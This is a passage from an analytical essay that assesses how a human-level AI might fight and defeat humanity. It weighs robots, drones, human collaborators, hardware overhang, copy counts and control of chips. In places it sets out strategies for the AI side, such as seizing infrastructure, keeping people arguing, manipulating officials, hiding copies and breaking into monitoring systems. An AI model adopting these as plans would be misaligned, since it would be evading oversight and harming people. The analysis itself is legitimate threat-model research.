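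The calculation must leave out most of the energy that kept the Zephyr in the air, which presumably came from the sun. AI Impacts notes that it left out the energy the Zephyr gains from sunlight, just as it left out the energy the animals gain from wind, so the albatross's score is also inflated. AI Impacts added the Zephyr only in 2022. Without it, the albatross beats the 747 on the second measure by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7, and evolution leads on both measures.

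The usual reply is that aircraft never needed to be more efficient than birds, because their advantage is power. At a cruising speed of 250 metres per second, the 747's score means it burns fuel at about 120 megawatts, enough to carry 400 people across an ocean in half a day. Living things can't handle power on that scale because flesh can't survive the temperatures inside a jet engine.

This reply, like the one about brains and computers, holds only as long as the energy supply isn't cut off. Unlike albatrosses, which find their own food, aircraft depend on fuel plants. In 1944 German factories built more fighters than ever, but Allied bombing of Germany's fuel plants left many of them on the ground.

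### The rainforest argument

Another argument for a lasting human advantage is that living workers will stay cheaper than machines of similar versatility in unstructured places such as rainforests, mountains, swamps and disaster zones. In a rainforest, the air is hot and wet, insects get into equipment, and falling trees cut power lines and block roads. A robot there needs cooling, sealed joints, regular cleaning and electricity, whereas a person sweats, fights off infections, heals and can eat food that grows nearby.

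The second part of the argument is that much human work consists of odd local jobs that need an unusual mixture of skills, and each one might take an AI a lot of effort to model and automate. An AI that cared about using resources well would then have good reason to leave both the rainforest and the odd jobs to people.

The argument depends on a person costing orders of magnitude less to keep working in such places than an equally versatile robot would, but nobody has measured this gap. Its size depends heavily on the robot's price and how long it lasts. As a made-up example, suppose a robot costs $30,000, including repairs, and lasts 10,000 working hours in a warehouse, so it costs $3 an hour. If damp and dirt cut its life in the forest to 1,000 hours, it costs $30 an hour, 15 times as much as a local worker paid $2. If better seals bring its life back to 10,000 hours, the worker is only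 a third cheaper, and a robot at half the price would cost less than the worker.

People also cope less well with jungles than the argument implies. In 1943, the British army in Burma evacuated about 120 sick soldiers for every wounded one. People who live in rainforests, like Henrich's hunter-gatherers, do far better, but there are few of them.

If human labour really is cheaper than robots and always will be, an AI has a reason to keep people alive, but that doesn't help people win. In the Congo around 1900, King Leopold of Belgium's regime needed rubber from the forest, and local people were much better at collecting it than any European or machine. The regime forced them to collect it by taking hostages. People could likewise be the cheapest labour available to an AI and still be subjugated, which counts as defeat.

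In a war, the AI might not need to control the forest. It could leave the people there alone and hold the ports, power stations and chip factories, which stand on flat ground with good roads. Humans could take refuge in unstructured places, but to win they would still have to come out and attack.

### What robots could do in late 2026

The most impressive factory result for robot dexterity came in November, when *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Mercedes-Benz tried the model on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoids picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A second Google model kept track of the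 overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google did not say how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. Without the number of attempts, the 96% success rate is hard to interpret, because 24 successes in 25 attempts would give the same figure as 9,600 in 10,000. It is also unclear what counted as one success. If it was a single bracket, a robot would complete a set of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96^20). The trial was also a proof of concept with one kind of part, in a factory where people could step in.

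Google's laboratory results for the same model vary much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier Google model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks.

Progress like this has been quick. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that Gemini Robotics 2 could control a whole humanoid, including its legs, for the first time. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model picked things up off the floor in 45.7% of attempts and unscrewed a light bulb in 92%. It succeeded in only 36% of attempts to screw a bulb in, which also requires lining up the thread.

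General-purpose language models can also control robots now, mostly by writing code. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several of them on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

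GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

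The test takes place in a simulation, where nothing wears out permanently and cloth and water can behave differently from the real things. It also doesn't include anyone who might want the robot to fail. But the model had only five practice attempts, and it would presumably do better with weeks to prepare for one job.

Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF tests models on two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks that every earlier model had failed. XDOF expects models to soon be too good for the test to be of much use.

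The best language model completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on another benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems. Playground also measures the odds that the leading system will outscore π0, the best system in October 2024. For the first two years, the odds took roughly five months to double. The doubling time has dropped to around five weeks since September, and the odds are now about 100 to 1.

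If that pace continued for another year, Playground calculates, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at $12 and about 3 minutes each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. The fast trend covers less than three months, and most of the jump came from two models released eight days apart, so it is weak evidence for a forecast. The slower trend seems a safer guide, though even that would make robots much more useful within a few years.

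Speed is a separate problem. In a September experiment, GPT-6 Astra steered a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, but the robot kept going for only 5 seconds because the model was too slow. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes this experiment and the usual solution, in which the large model sets where the hand should go and a small, fast program calculates how to move each joint. This works well unless the plan has to change quickly, as it often would in a fight. The same model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

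EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google sees the main difficulties as unpredictable conditions and the need for a lot of physical data. Better simulation could ease both. For now, robots can do prepared jobs in tidy places, but nobody has shown that they could keep a power station running through a winter without people.

### How many bodies, and how soon

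Better software would help an AI only to the extent that there were robots to run it on. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world makes and how fast production could grow. It considers a scenario in which robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual work, making demand nearly unlimited from the end of 2027. The last two columns of the table give yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

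| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. The six-month doubling time for humanoids is less impressive than it looks, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

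Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how much a surge in demand would speed up robot production. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the annual growth factor became 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, it became 1.4 times as large. They applied this range to robots such as four-legged ones, whose output has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold, or a doubling about every five to seven months.

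This method gave an estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which is higher than the estimate Denain and Rivière settled on after looking at what production requires. The first delay is building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and 6 to 9 months is probably the fastest possible in China. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as 6 months.

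Parts come next. The world makes more than enough cameras, batteries and bearings, but humanoids also need high-precision reducers, which are gearboxes that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into a slow, strong movement. A typical design uses six of one type, the planetary reducer. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

even if every planetary reducer went into a humanoid. That is about 30 times the output of 2025. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think that output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold in a surge.

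Their calculation assumes a fairly cheap robot with simple hands. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators (the devices that move its joints) in each hand, and if many manufacturers copied this, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. The robots best able to replace a maintenance worker would therefore also be the slowest to produce in large numbers. Better software might partly reduce the need for complex hands, since some robots already do precise work with plain grippers.

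If factories made ten million humanoids a year, one year's output would be one humanoid for every 800 people. But only about one person in 400 is a soldier on active duty. If the robots were available for fighting and most people were not, the two sides would be closer in number, with about one robot for every two soldiers.

All these projections assume that humans run the expansion. Denain and Rivière explicitly assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers do the work throughout. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. The figures leave out AI managers, and also robots that build robots, which the section on takeoff covers.

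This assumption makes the projections much more relevant to the years before a conflict than to the conflict itself. In peacetime, people would build millions of robots because they were useful. If AI already ran those robots when the fighting started, it would have bodies without having built any. If the robots ran on separate software and had many owners, the AI would first have to gain control of them, and some owners would switch theirs off.

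Once fighting began, few workers would knowingly build soldiers for the enemy, and 20 enormous factories would be as hard to hide or defend as the data centres that drones hit this year. Reducers would be a weak point, because a few clusters of Chinese suppliers make a large share of them. The AI side might then have to fight mostly with the robots it already had, without being able to replace those that broke.

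### Drones

An AI that wanted only to fight would probably choose drones over humanoids. Factories already make millions of drones, and drones need no hands or legs, so humanoids' problems with laundry and light bulbs don't apply to them.

In the war in Ukraine, the typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target through a video link. It costs a few hundred dollars and usually flies for less than half an hour. By 2025, Ukrainian officers and outside analysts were attributing well over half of the casualties at the front to drones. According to Denain and Rivière, makers of FPV drones started in small workshops and quickly reached an output of more than 2 million a year without purpose-built factories. Propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit output, but propellers are much easier to make than reducers.

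Small machines therefore already do much of the killing, and AI can take over the pilot's job. People still assemble the drones, truck them to the front, fit the explosives, charge the batteries and collect the wreckage when jamming brings a drone down. Robots are still bad at this kind of work.

Drones are also better at killing soldiers than at doing their jobs. After years of drone warfare, both armies in Ukraine still send infantry to hold trenches, because a drone can't stay in a cellar for two weeks and search everyone who comes past. This may be changing. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. This shows that machines can sometimes make people surrender, although capturing one position doesn't amount to occupying a country.

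Humans would also have drones, at least at first, and the AI side has more large, fixed targets to protect. Cheap drones seem to help whichever side has less to lose from a long exchange of attacks. People scattered across the countryside have few targets worth attacking with a drone, while an AI can't survive without at least some of its data centres and power stations. But drones would also make it dangerous for people to gather, travel or work in the open, and cities can't function for long without all three.

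### Acting through people

A common argument is that an AI wouldn't need its own robots or drones, because it could act through people and existing machines. People already do a lot of physical work for employers and customers they have never met. An AI could hire them if it had money, or persuade, deceive or threaten them if it didn't. One thought experiment imagines a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. We would be right to worry about them if they wanted to overthrow us.

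An AI could also use existing machines, since software already controls much of the equipment in factories, ports and power networks, and a growing number of vehicles. But people still have to load, refuel and repair these machines, usually within days, so an AI that took control of them would soon need people again.

How far the reply works depends on why people cooperate. Many people could help an AI without knowing it. A builder who puts up a warehouse for an unfamiliar company has no reason to ask whether its director is human. Such help could be plentiful before a conflict, but most of it would end once the fighting was public and people began to check who was paying them.

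Other people might help knowingly, some for money or out of fear, and some because they hated another group of humans more than they feared the AI. A government that was losing a war might accept an AI's help and give it land, electricity and soldiers in return. This seems the most dangerous form of cooperation, because it doesn't depend on secrecy, and a state can protect data centres and factories in a way that no private helper can.

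History offers some support, since Britain, a small foreign power, conquered India's much larger population mostly by using that population's own soldiers and quarrels. Just before the 1857 rebellion, about five of every six soldiers under British command in India were Indian. When much of the army in Bengal rebelled, the British won partly because other Indian troops stayed on their side, but they also brought reinforcements from overseas. An AI without robots would have no such force of its own if its human helpers changed their minds.

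An AI could need few human helpers compared with the world's population. Denain and Rivière think about 160,000 people could build and run enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year, which is about one person in 50,000. The AI would need more people than that, because the factories depend on miners, lorry drivers, chip makers and farmers elsewhere. But a single large country might supply most of them, so an AI could lose the cooperation of nearly everyone outside that country and keep going.

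Refusing to cooperate could therefore be effective against an AI, but it is hard to organise. Each power-station worker who walks out loses a wage and may cut off the neighbours' electricity, while others can stay at work and leave the sacrifice to them. Refusal would work best if people acted early and agreed on who the enemy was, and a capable AI would have a strong reason to keep them arguing about that. Refusal will also become less effective as robots improve, and an AI that became self-sufficient in Cotra's sense could ignore it.

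## Hardware overhang: how many copies could run at once

Building a robot takes a factory and many parts, but starting another copy of a trained AI takes only an available computer and the time to load the weights. The AI side could therefore run an enormous number of copies even if it had very few robots, as long as there were enough computers.

In a hardware overhang, enough computers to run many copies of the first powerful AI already exist when it arrives. Their owners could switch them over to it and soon have many copies running. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite situation, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first human-level AI might then take up a whole data centre, and running a second would require building another.

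In that second case, humanity would face a single AI that is about as capable as one office worker and uses a huge amount of electricity, so it would hardly need its biological advantages. With an overhang, there could be millions of these AIs running at once.

### Why training leaves room for copies

The number of copies that can run at once is

copies = available FLOP/s / FLOP/s per copy

The number of copies that could run at once tends to be large because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token of training data, while inference takes about 2 per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Training therefore takes about as much computation as running the model on three times as many tokens. For Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 45 trillion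 tokens. One copy working at 10 tokens a second, slightly faster than people think in words, would need more than 140,000 years to process that many.

The training hardware does all that work in months. If training lasts T seconds and each copy then handles r tokens a second, the same hardware can run

copies = 3D / (T × r)

With 15 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training and 10 tokens a second per copy, this gives about 520,000 copies. Model size doesn't appear in the formula because a bigger model needs proportionally more hardware both to run each copy and to finish training in the same time.

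### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat all of humanity, because there could be so many of them. He supposed that the first human-level AI would appear around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train and need 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Then

10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

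so the computation that trained the AI would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. How many could run at the same moment depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies. If it took 100 days, there would have to be more machines, and they could run more than a billion.

Karnofsky adapted both figures from "biological anchors", Cotra's 2020 report, which also contains the evolutionary anchor. His running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate would give 30 million copies for a year instead of 300 million. His training cost is about ten times what the report expected to be available by 2036. One of the report's more optimistic methods gave roughly a 30% chance that this much would be enough.

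Three hundred million AIs would equal only about 6% of the world's working-age population, so people would still heavily outnumber them. But most people are busy growing food, driving lorries and looking after one another. Karnofsky imagined AIs with the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, all willing to work together. In his scenario, they would behave well at first, and people would run more and more of them for profit. Meanwhile, the AIs would earn money, recruit human allies and acquire property where nobody could switch them off. They would use these sites to build or take control of enough weapons to win.

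*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a forum post that works through this argument, estimates that 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. It therefore predicts that a government would be heavily involved in funding the first human-level AI.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate for a model that already existed. He assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which requires hardware that performs 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Davidson also expected each new generation to have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data, which would allow 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. As the formula shows, the increase would come entirely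 from the extra data.

### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

In late 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the chips it was already using to serve customers. Each digital worker is equivalent to one human worker, but only on tasks that AI could do at the time.

The first step was to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day. Going by press reports, OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and used 44% of it, or 480,000 H100s, for inference (running models). Chips running models achieve only 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed, so OpenAI could do about 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) a day for inference. GPT-5 needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

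An estimate based on actual use was similar. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If these averaged 4,000 tokens, and other software using OpenAI's models added another quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 19 trillion.

The second step was to convert tokens into days of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks that took people an hour, as timed by the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

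Combining these approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Even 400,000 workers would make a large organisation, and 7 million is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. But the top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, so the 7 million estimate is very uncertain.

Epoch AI also tried the older method of dividing computing power by what a brain needs. Its figure of 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, which Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, OpenAI could run only about 100,000 copies. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times fewer than its main estimate, but the difference is 60 to 70 times by its own figures.

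Part of that difference comes from working hours. The main estimate divides the tokens produced in 24 hours by the number a person needs for an eight-hour day, so a machine that runs around the clock counts as three workers. Counting the simulated brains the same way gives about 350,000 workers, one-twentieth of 7 million. Most of the remaining difference exists because GPT-5 did these particular tasks with far less computation than a brain is thought to need.

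### Estimates from 2026

In October, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gave a much larger forecast, covering the whole world's hardware instead of one company's. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, whose supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye used projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run.

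They found this hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works 40, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. Delays in building data centres could put some of the chips into use later than the forecast assumes.

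Li and Bye counted hours of work, and they note that the quality varies. An agent that works all week contributes as many hours as 4.2 employees, even if nobody can use what it produces. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met its standard for an employee. A human-level AI would do better by definition, but it might need more computation per hour than today's agents.

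*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* puts the number far lower, at about 6.8 million agents worldwide in early 2026, each producing 100 tokens a second. It assumes that 60% of the world's AI chips were running models and that providers kept half of that capacity spare for busy periods. There was enough electricity for about 15 million agents, so chips were the limit, as in the section on energy.

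Much of the difference comes from the date, because Li and Bye include chips not yet made. Newer chips also run more agents per FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

### What one training run's hardware could support

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^30 that Karnofsky assumed. The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026). A reply to that post points out that the largest Claude models could have used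 more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

Spread over 100 days, 10^26 operations come to

10^26 / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The number of copies that the same hardware could run depends on what one copy needs:

| Assumption about one copy | FLOP/s per copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens a second at 100 billion FLOP each | 10^12 | 12 million |
| 10 tokens a second at 600 billion FLOP each | 6 × 10^12 | 2 million |
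| Karnofsky's assumption | 10^14 | 120,000 |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | 10^15 | 12,000 |

These figures are too high, because chips do less useful work when they run models than when they train them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that chips reach about 40% of their theoretical maximum in training, while Epoch AI put the figure for inference at 5 to 30%. The same hardware would then perform between an eighth and three quarters as many operations per second as in training, which cuts the range in the first two rows to between about 250,000 and 9 million copies.

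A copy that works at 10 tokens a second may also do much less than a person. If a day's work takes 2.5 million tokens, each token takes 250 billion FLOP, and the hardware runs at 30% of its training rate, the hardware would do the work of about 480,000 people. That is as many as a large company employs, but hundreds of times fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million.

The overhang could still be large, because the less hardware it takes to train a human-level AI, the more of the world's chips are left over to run it. At 40% of its maximum, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the training run needs 29,000 of them. That is 6% of what OpenAI alone was using to serve customers in 2025.

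Dean forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 15 workers per H100, so that many chips could support nearly 600 million workers. This crude estimate falls within Li and Bye's range. The number of copies in a conflict therefore depends much more on how many of the world's chips the AI can use than on the hardware that trained it.

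Training that takes little compute also gives the AI side more places to recover. backslashN worries that governments would struggle to enforce an agreement on AI if dangerous models could be trained on computing clusters too small to monitor. Humans would have the same problem in a war, because destroying the biggest data centres might leave many smaller ones that could train a replacement.

### Long reasoning, speed and memory

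All these estimates fall if an AI has to think for a long time to perform at human level. If each task took 1,000 times as many tokens as assumed above, the estimate of 600 million workers would fall to 600,000, and OpenAI's 7 million would fall to 7,000.

Human-level AIs could well be scarce at first, even if chips were plentiful. Developers can often get better answers from an existing model by letting it reason for longer, so they might reach human level that way before they trained a model that could do the same work with less computing power. Davidson expected the first AI workforce to be smaller than the human one for this reason. How long the shortage lasted would depend on how fast developers reduced the computing power each copy needed, which is part of the question of takeoff.

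The AI side also has to choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Dean illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical chips, of the kind a leading company might use in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. If each chip serves as many copies as it can, there are 440,000 copies, each running at 45 tokens a second. If the chips work in groups of ten and each group serves only ten copies, there are 1,000 copies, each running at 1,350 tokens a second.

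Each fast copy runs 30 times as fast as a slow one, but together the fast copies produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. An AI would presumably accept that loss when time was short and each step of a job depended on the last, as when responding to an attack. The slow copies would be better for searching a million computer networks for weaknesses.

Memory also limits how many copies a chip can run. Copies on the same chip can share one set of weights, but each needs its own space for the text it is working on. In Dean's example, the weights take up 5 of a chip's 17.8 terabytes, and another 11 terabytes hold the working text of 440 copies, or 25 gigabytes each. That is enough for about 20,000 tokens, the length of a long report. An agent working with 200,000 tokens would need ten times as much space, so each chip could run only 44 copies. Better designs can store the text more compactly,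 but copies working with a lot of text will always need more memory than copies answering short questions.

### Shared blind spots

A million copies of an AI can do a million jobs at once, but their judgments aren't independent. Suppose each of ten people has a 10% chance of missing a trap. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If ten identical copies read the same evidence and reason in the same way, the chance that they all miss it stays close to 10%, and adding another million copies hardly changes it.

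In a war, a trick as effective as the one that beat KataGo could mislead the AI side everywhere on the same day. If an argument or hidden text turned one copy against its own side, it might also turn many others.

The AI could reduce this risk by giving copies different information, telling some to argue against the plan, or using several models. These measures all help, but models that learned from much the same text may still share mistakes. Using several models also gives up some advantages of exact copies, such as being able to easily pool what they learn.

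Every copy that humans rely on could also have the same blind spot. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, both may overlook the same flaw or have the same goal.

### Managing a million workers

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* discusses what a manager would do with 100, 1,000 or a million new staff. Somebody has to decide what each one does, in what order, and how to combine the results. According to the post, a million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage, whereas even 1,000 office workers need careful organisation to keep them out of each other's way.

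An AI side could appoint copies as managers. If each manager supervised ten others, a million workers would need about 111,000 managers in six layers, which would add only 11% to the computing needed. Lost information would be a bigger problem, because news from the bottom would pass through six summaries before reaching the top, and each summary could leave out an important detail. Human armies have the same problem, and people also read reports more slowly than AI copies would.

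Copies may be unusually good at working together, because each can predict how the others think. According to the post, training would probably also teach them to work in teams, but somebody would have to design them to share a goal and lack self-interest. Two copies with identical weights can still disagree if one has spent a month guarding a port and the other has spent it negotiating with a government.

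Some jobs can't be divided at all. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, N copies can speed it up by at most

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If 10% of a task must be done in sequence, a thousand copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and a million finish it about 10 times as fast. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that such limits could delay rapid progress in AI research even with millions of virtual researchers.

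Large numbers of copies may also be hard to use. According to the forum post, a new design is worth little until somebody has built, tested and mass-produced it. A wartime AI could skip regulatory approval and marketing, but it would still need factories. It would also have far more copies than robot bodies. OpenAI's 7 million digital workers outnumbered the humanoid robots made worldwide in 2025 by more than 400 to one.

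Copies would be most useful for jobs that each one could do almost alone, such as breaking into networks, watching camera feeds, piloting drones and talking to people. No human intelligence service has enough staff to assign someone to every senior official, officer and engineer in an enemy country, but an AI with a million spare copies could assign one to each of them, learn what that person wanted or feared, and write to them accordingly.

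For these purposes it hardly matters whether there are 300 million copies or 3 million. The forum post draws a similar conclusion about Karnofsky's whole argument, that an AI takeover is plausible but doesn't depend on such enormous numbers.

### Who controls the chips

The world's chips already have owners, and most are in use. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). Owners can switch busy chips to a new model, so an overhang doesn't require idle ones. But an AI that secretly took over a tenth of a company's chips would slow the service for customers, and people would start looking for the cause.

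An AI might not need to take over computers to run many copies of itself. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people run hundreds of millions of copies themselves because it is profitable. Those copies would already be working inside companies, armies and government offices when a conflict began. But each would have an assigned task and usually no private way to contact the others. To plan a revolt, they would have to generate tokens that the customer had paid for and the provider could read. How well these limits would protect people depends on whether anyone monitored the copies and whether the AIs had broken into the monitoring systems.

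If people were cautious and ran only a few human-level AIs, most of the world's chips would be running something else. The danger would instead be that an AI could escape and copy itself onto any machines it managed to hack or rent. Limiting the number of authorised copies is therefore safest when the other chips are also well guarded.

Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 5% of the world's total at the end of 2024, and forecast that the leading company would have 15 to 20% by the end of 2027. In August 2026, the analyst Dylan Patel argued in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the two companies can earn more from each chip than anyone else, and so can outbid everyone else for chips.

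Concentrated ownership of chips would let an AI that gained control of one company's systems reach a large share of the world's chips at once. It would also give humans fewer owners to persuade and fewer systems to shut down, so it probably helps whichever side acts first.

According to the forum post, the United States and China are likely to compete fiercely for chips in the years before human-level AI, and to move their research into hardened sites with their own power supplies. Such a site would protect the AI from foreign missiles and spies. If the AI turned on the people inside, the same walls and generators would protect it from everyone else, so it would have the safe headquarters that Karnofsky's scenario requires without having to build one.

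Even an AI with full control of its chips might not use most of them to run copies. Dean expects a leading company in 2027 to use about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating training data. More researchers would be of little use without computers to test their ideas on. An AI designing weapons would also need to run simulations, but one that was mainly hacking or flying drones could use nearly all its chips to run copies.

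### AIs on the human side

The argument from numbers assumes that the AIs are all on the same side. If humans have equally capable AIs that are loyal to them, the two sides split the hardware. An AI that held 20% of the world's chips would face four times as many copies running on the other 80%, as well as 8 billion people who can act physically.

Karnofsky considered the objection that AIs would keep one another in check because many companies and governments would have them. He replied that this doesn't help if the AIs have more in common with each other than with people and are willing to cooperate. The forum post adds that the AIs may be alike because rivals have economic reasons to copy the first design that works instead of inventing their own. The first generation could therefore be all loyal or all disloyal.

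This seems too pessimistic about AIs from rival developers, which would have different training and owners and might gain little from helping a rebellion. It is more convincing about copies of the rebel model. If the attacking AI also runs a country's air defences, the air force can hardly trust its own copies until it knows why the others rebelled.

Humans could instead rely on weaker models that they trusted more. These would need less computing power, so more copies could run at once. Li and Bye's figures suggest that the same chips could run ten or more copies of an efficient model for each copy of a top one. The weaker copies could watch networks, check software and sort through intelligence reports, though a cleverer opponent might fool them all in the same way.

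The remaining option is to switch off every AI within reach. That would stop the disloyal copies in known data centres, but it would also stop the loyal ones and disable any factories, hospitals and weapons that had come to depend on them. Any copies the AI had hidden elsewhere would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without AI help.

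## Takeoff: how long an AI would stay at human level

Every comparison between people and a human-level AI stops applying once the AI improves. In ten years a brain will still run on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much power AI will need or what it will be able to do. If AI stayed near human level for decades, its need for energy and practice and its lack of robots could matter throughout a war. If it stayed there for six weeks, people would spend most of the war fighting an AI smarter than they are.

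Takeoff also affects who would want to fight, and when. An AI that expected to be far stronger next year would have a good reason to avoid a fight until then, while people who expected the same would have a reason to act immediately. A war against an AI of roughly human level therefore seems most likely if humans start it, or if the AI expects them to shut it down or replace it.

### Fast and slow takeoff

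In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times as fast as the world economy does now.

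For a conflict, one year seems a sensible dividing line between a short takeoff and a long one. In less than a year, neither side could build many factories or train many recruits, so both would rely on roughly what they already had. A takeoff of several years would give both sides time to prepare, and the human advantages would matter for longer.

### AIs that improve AI software

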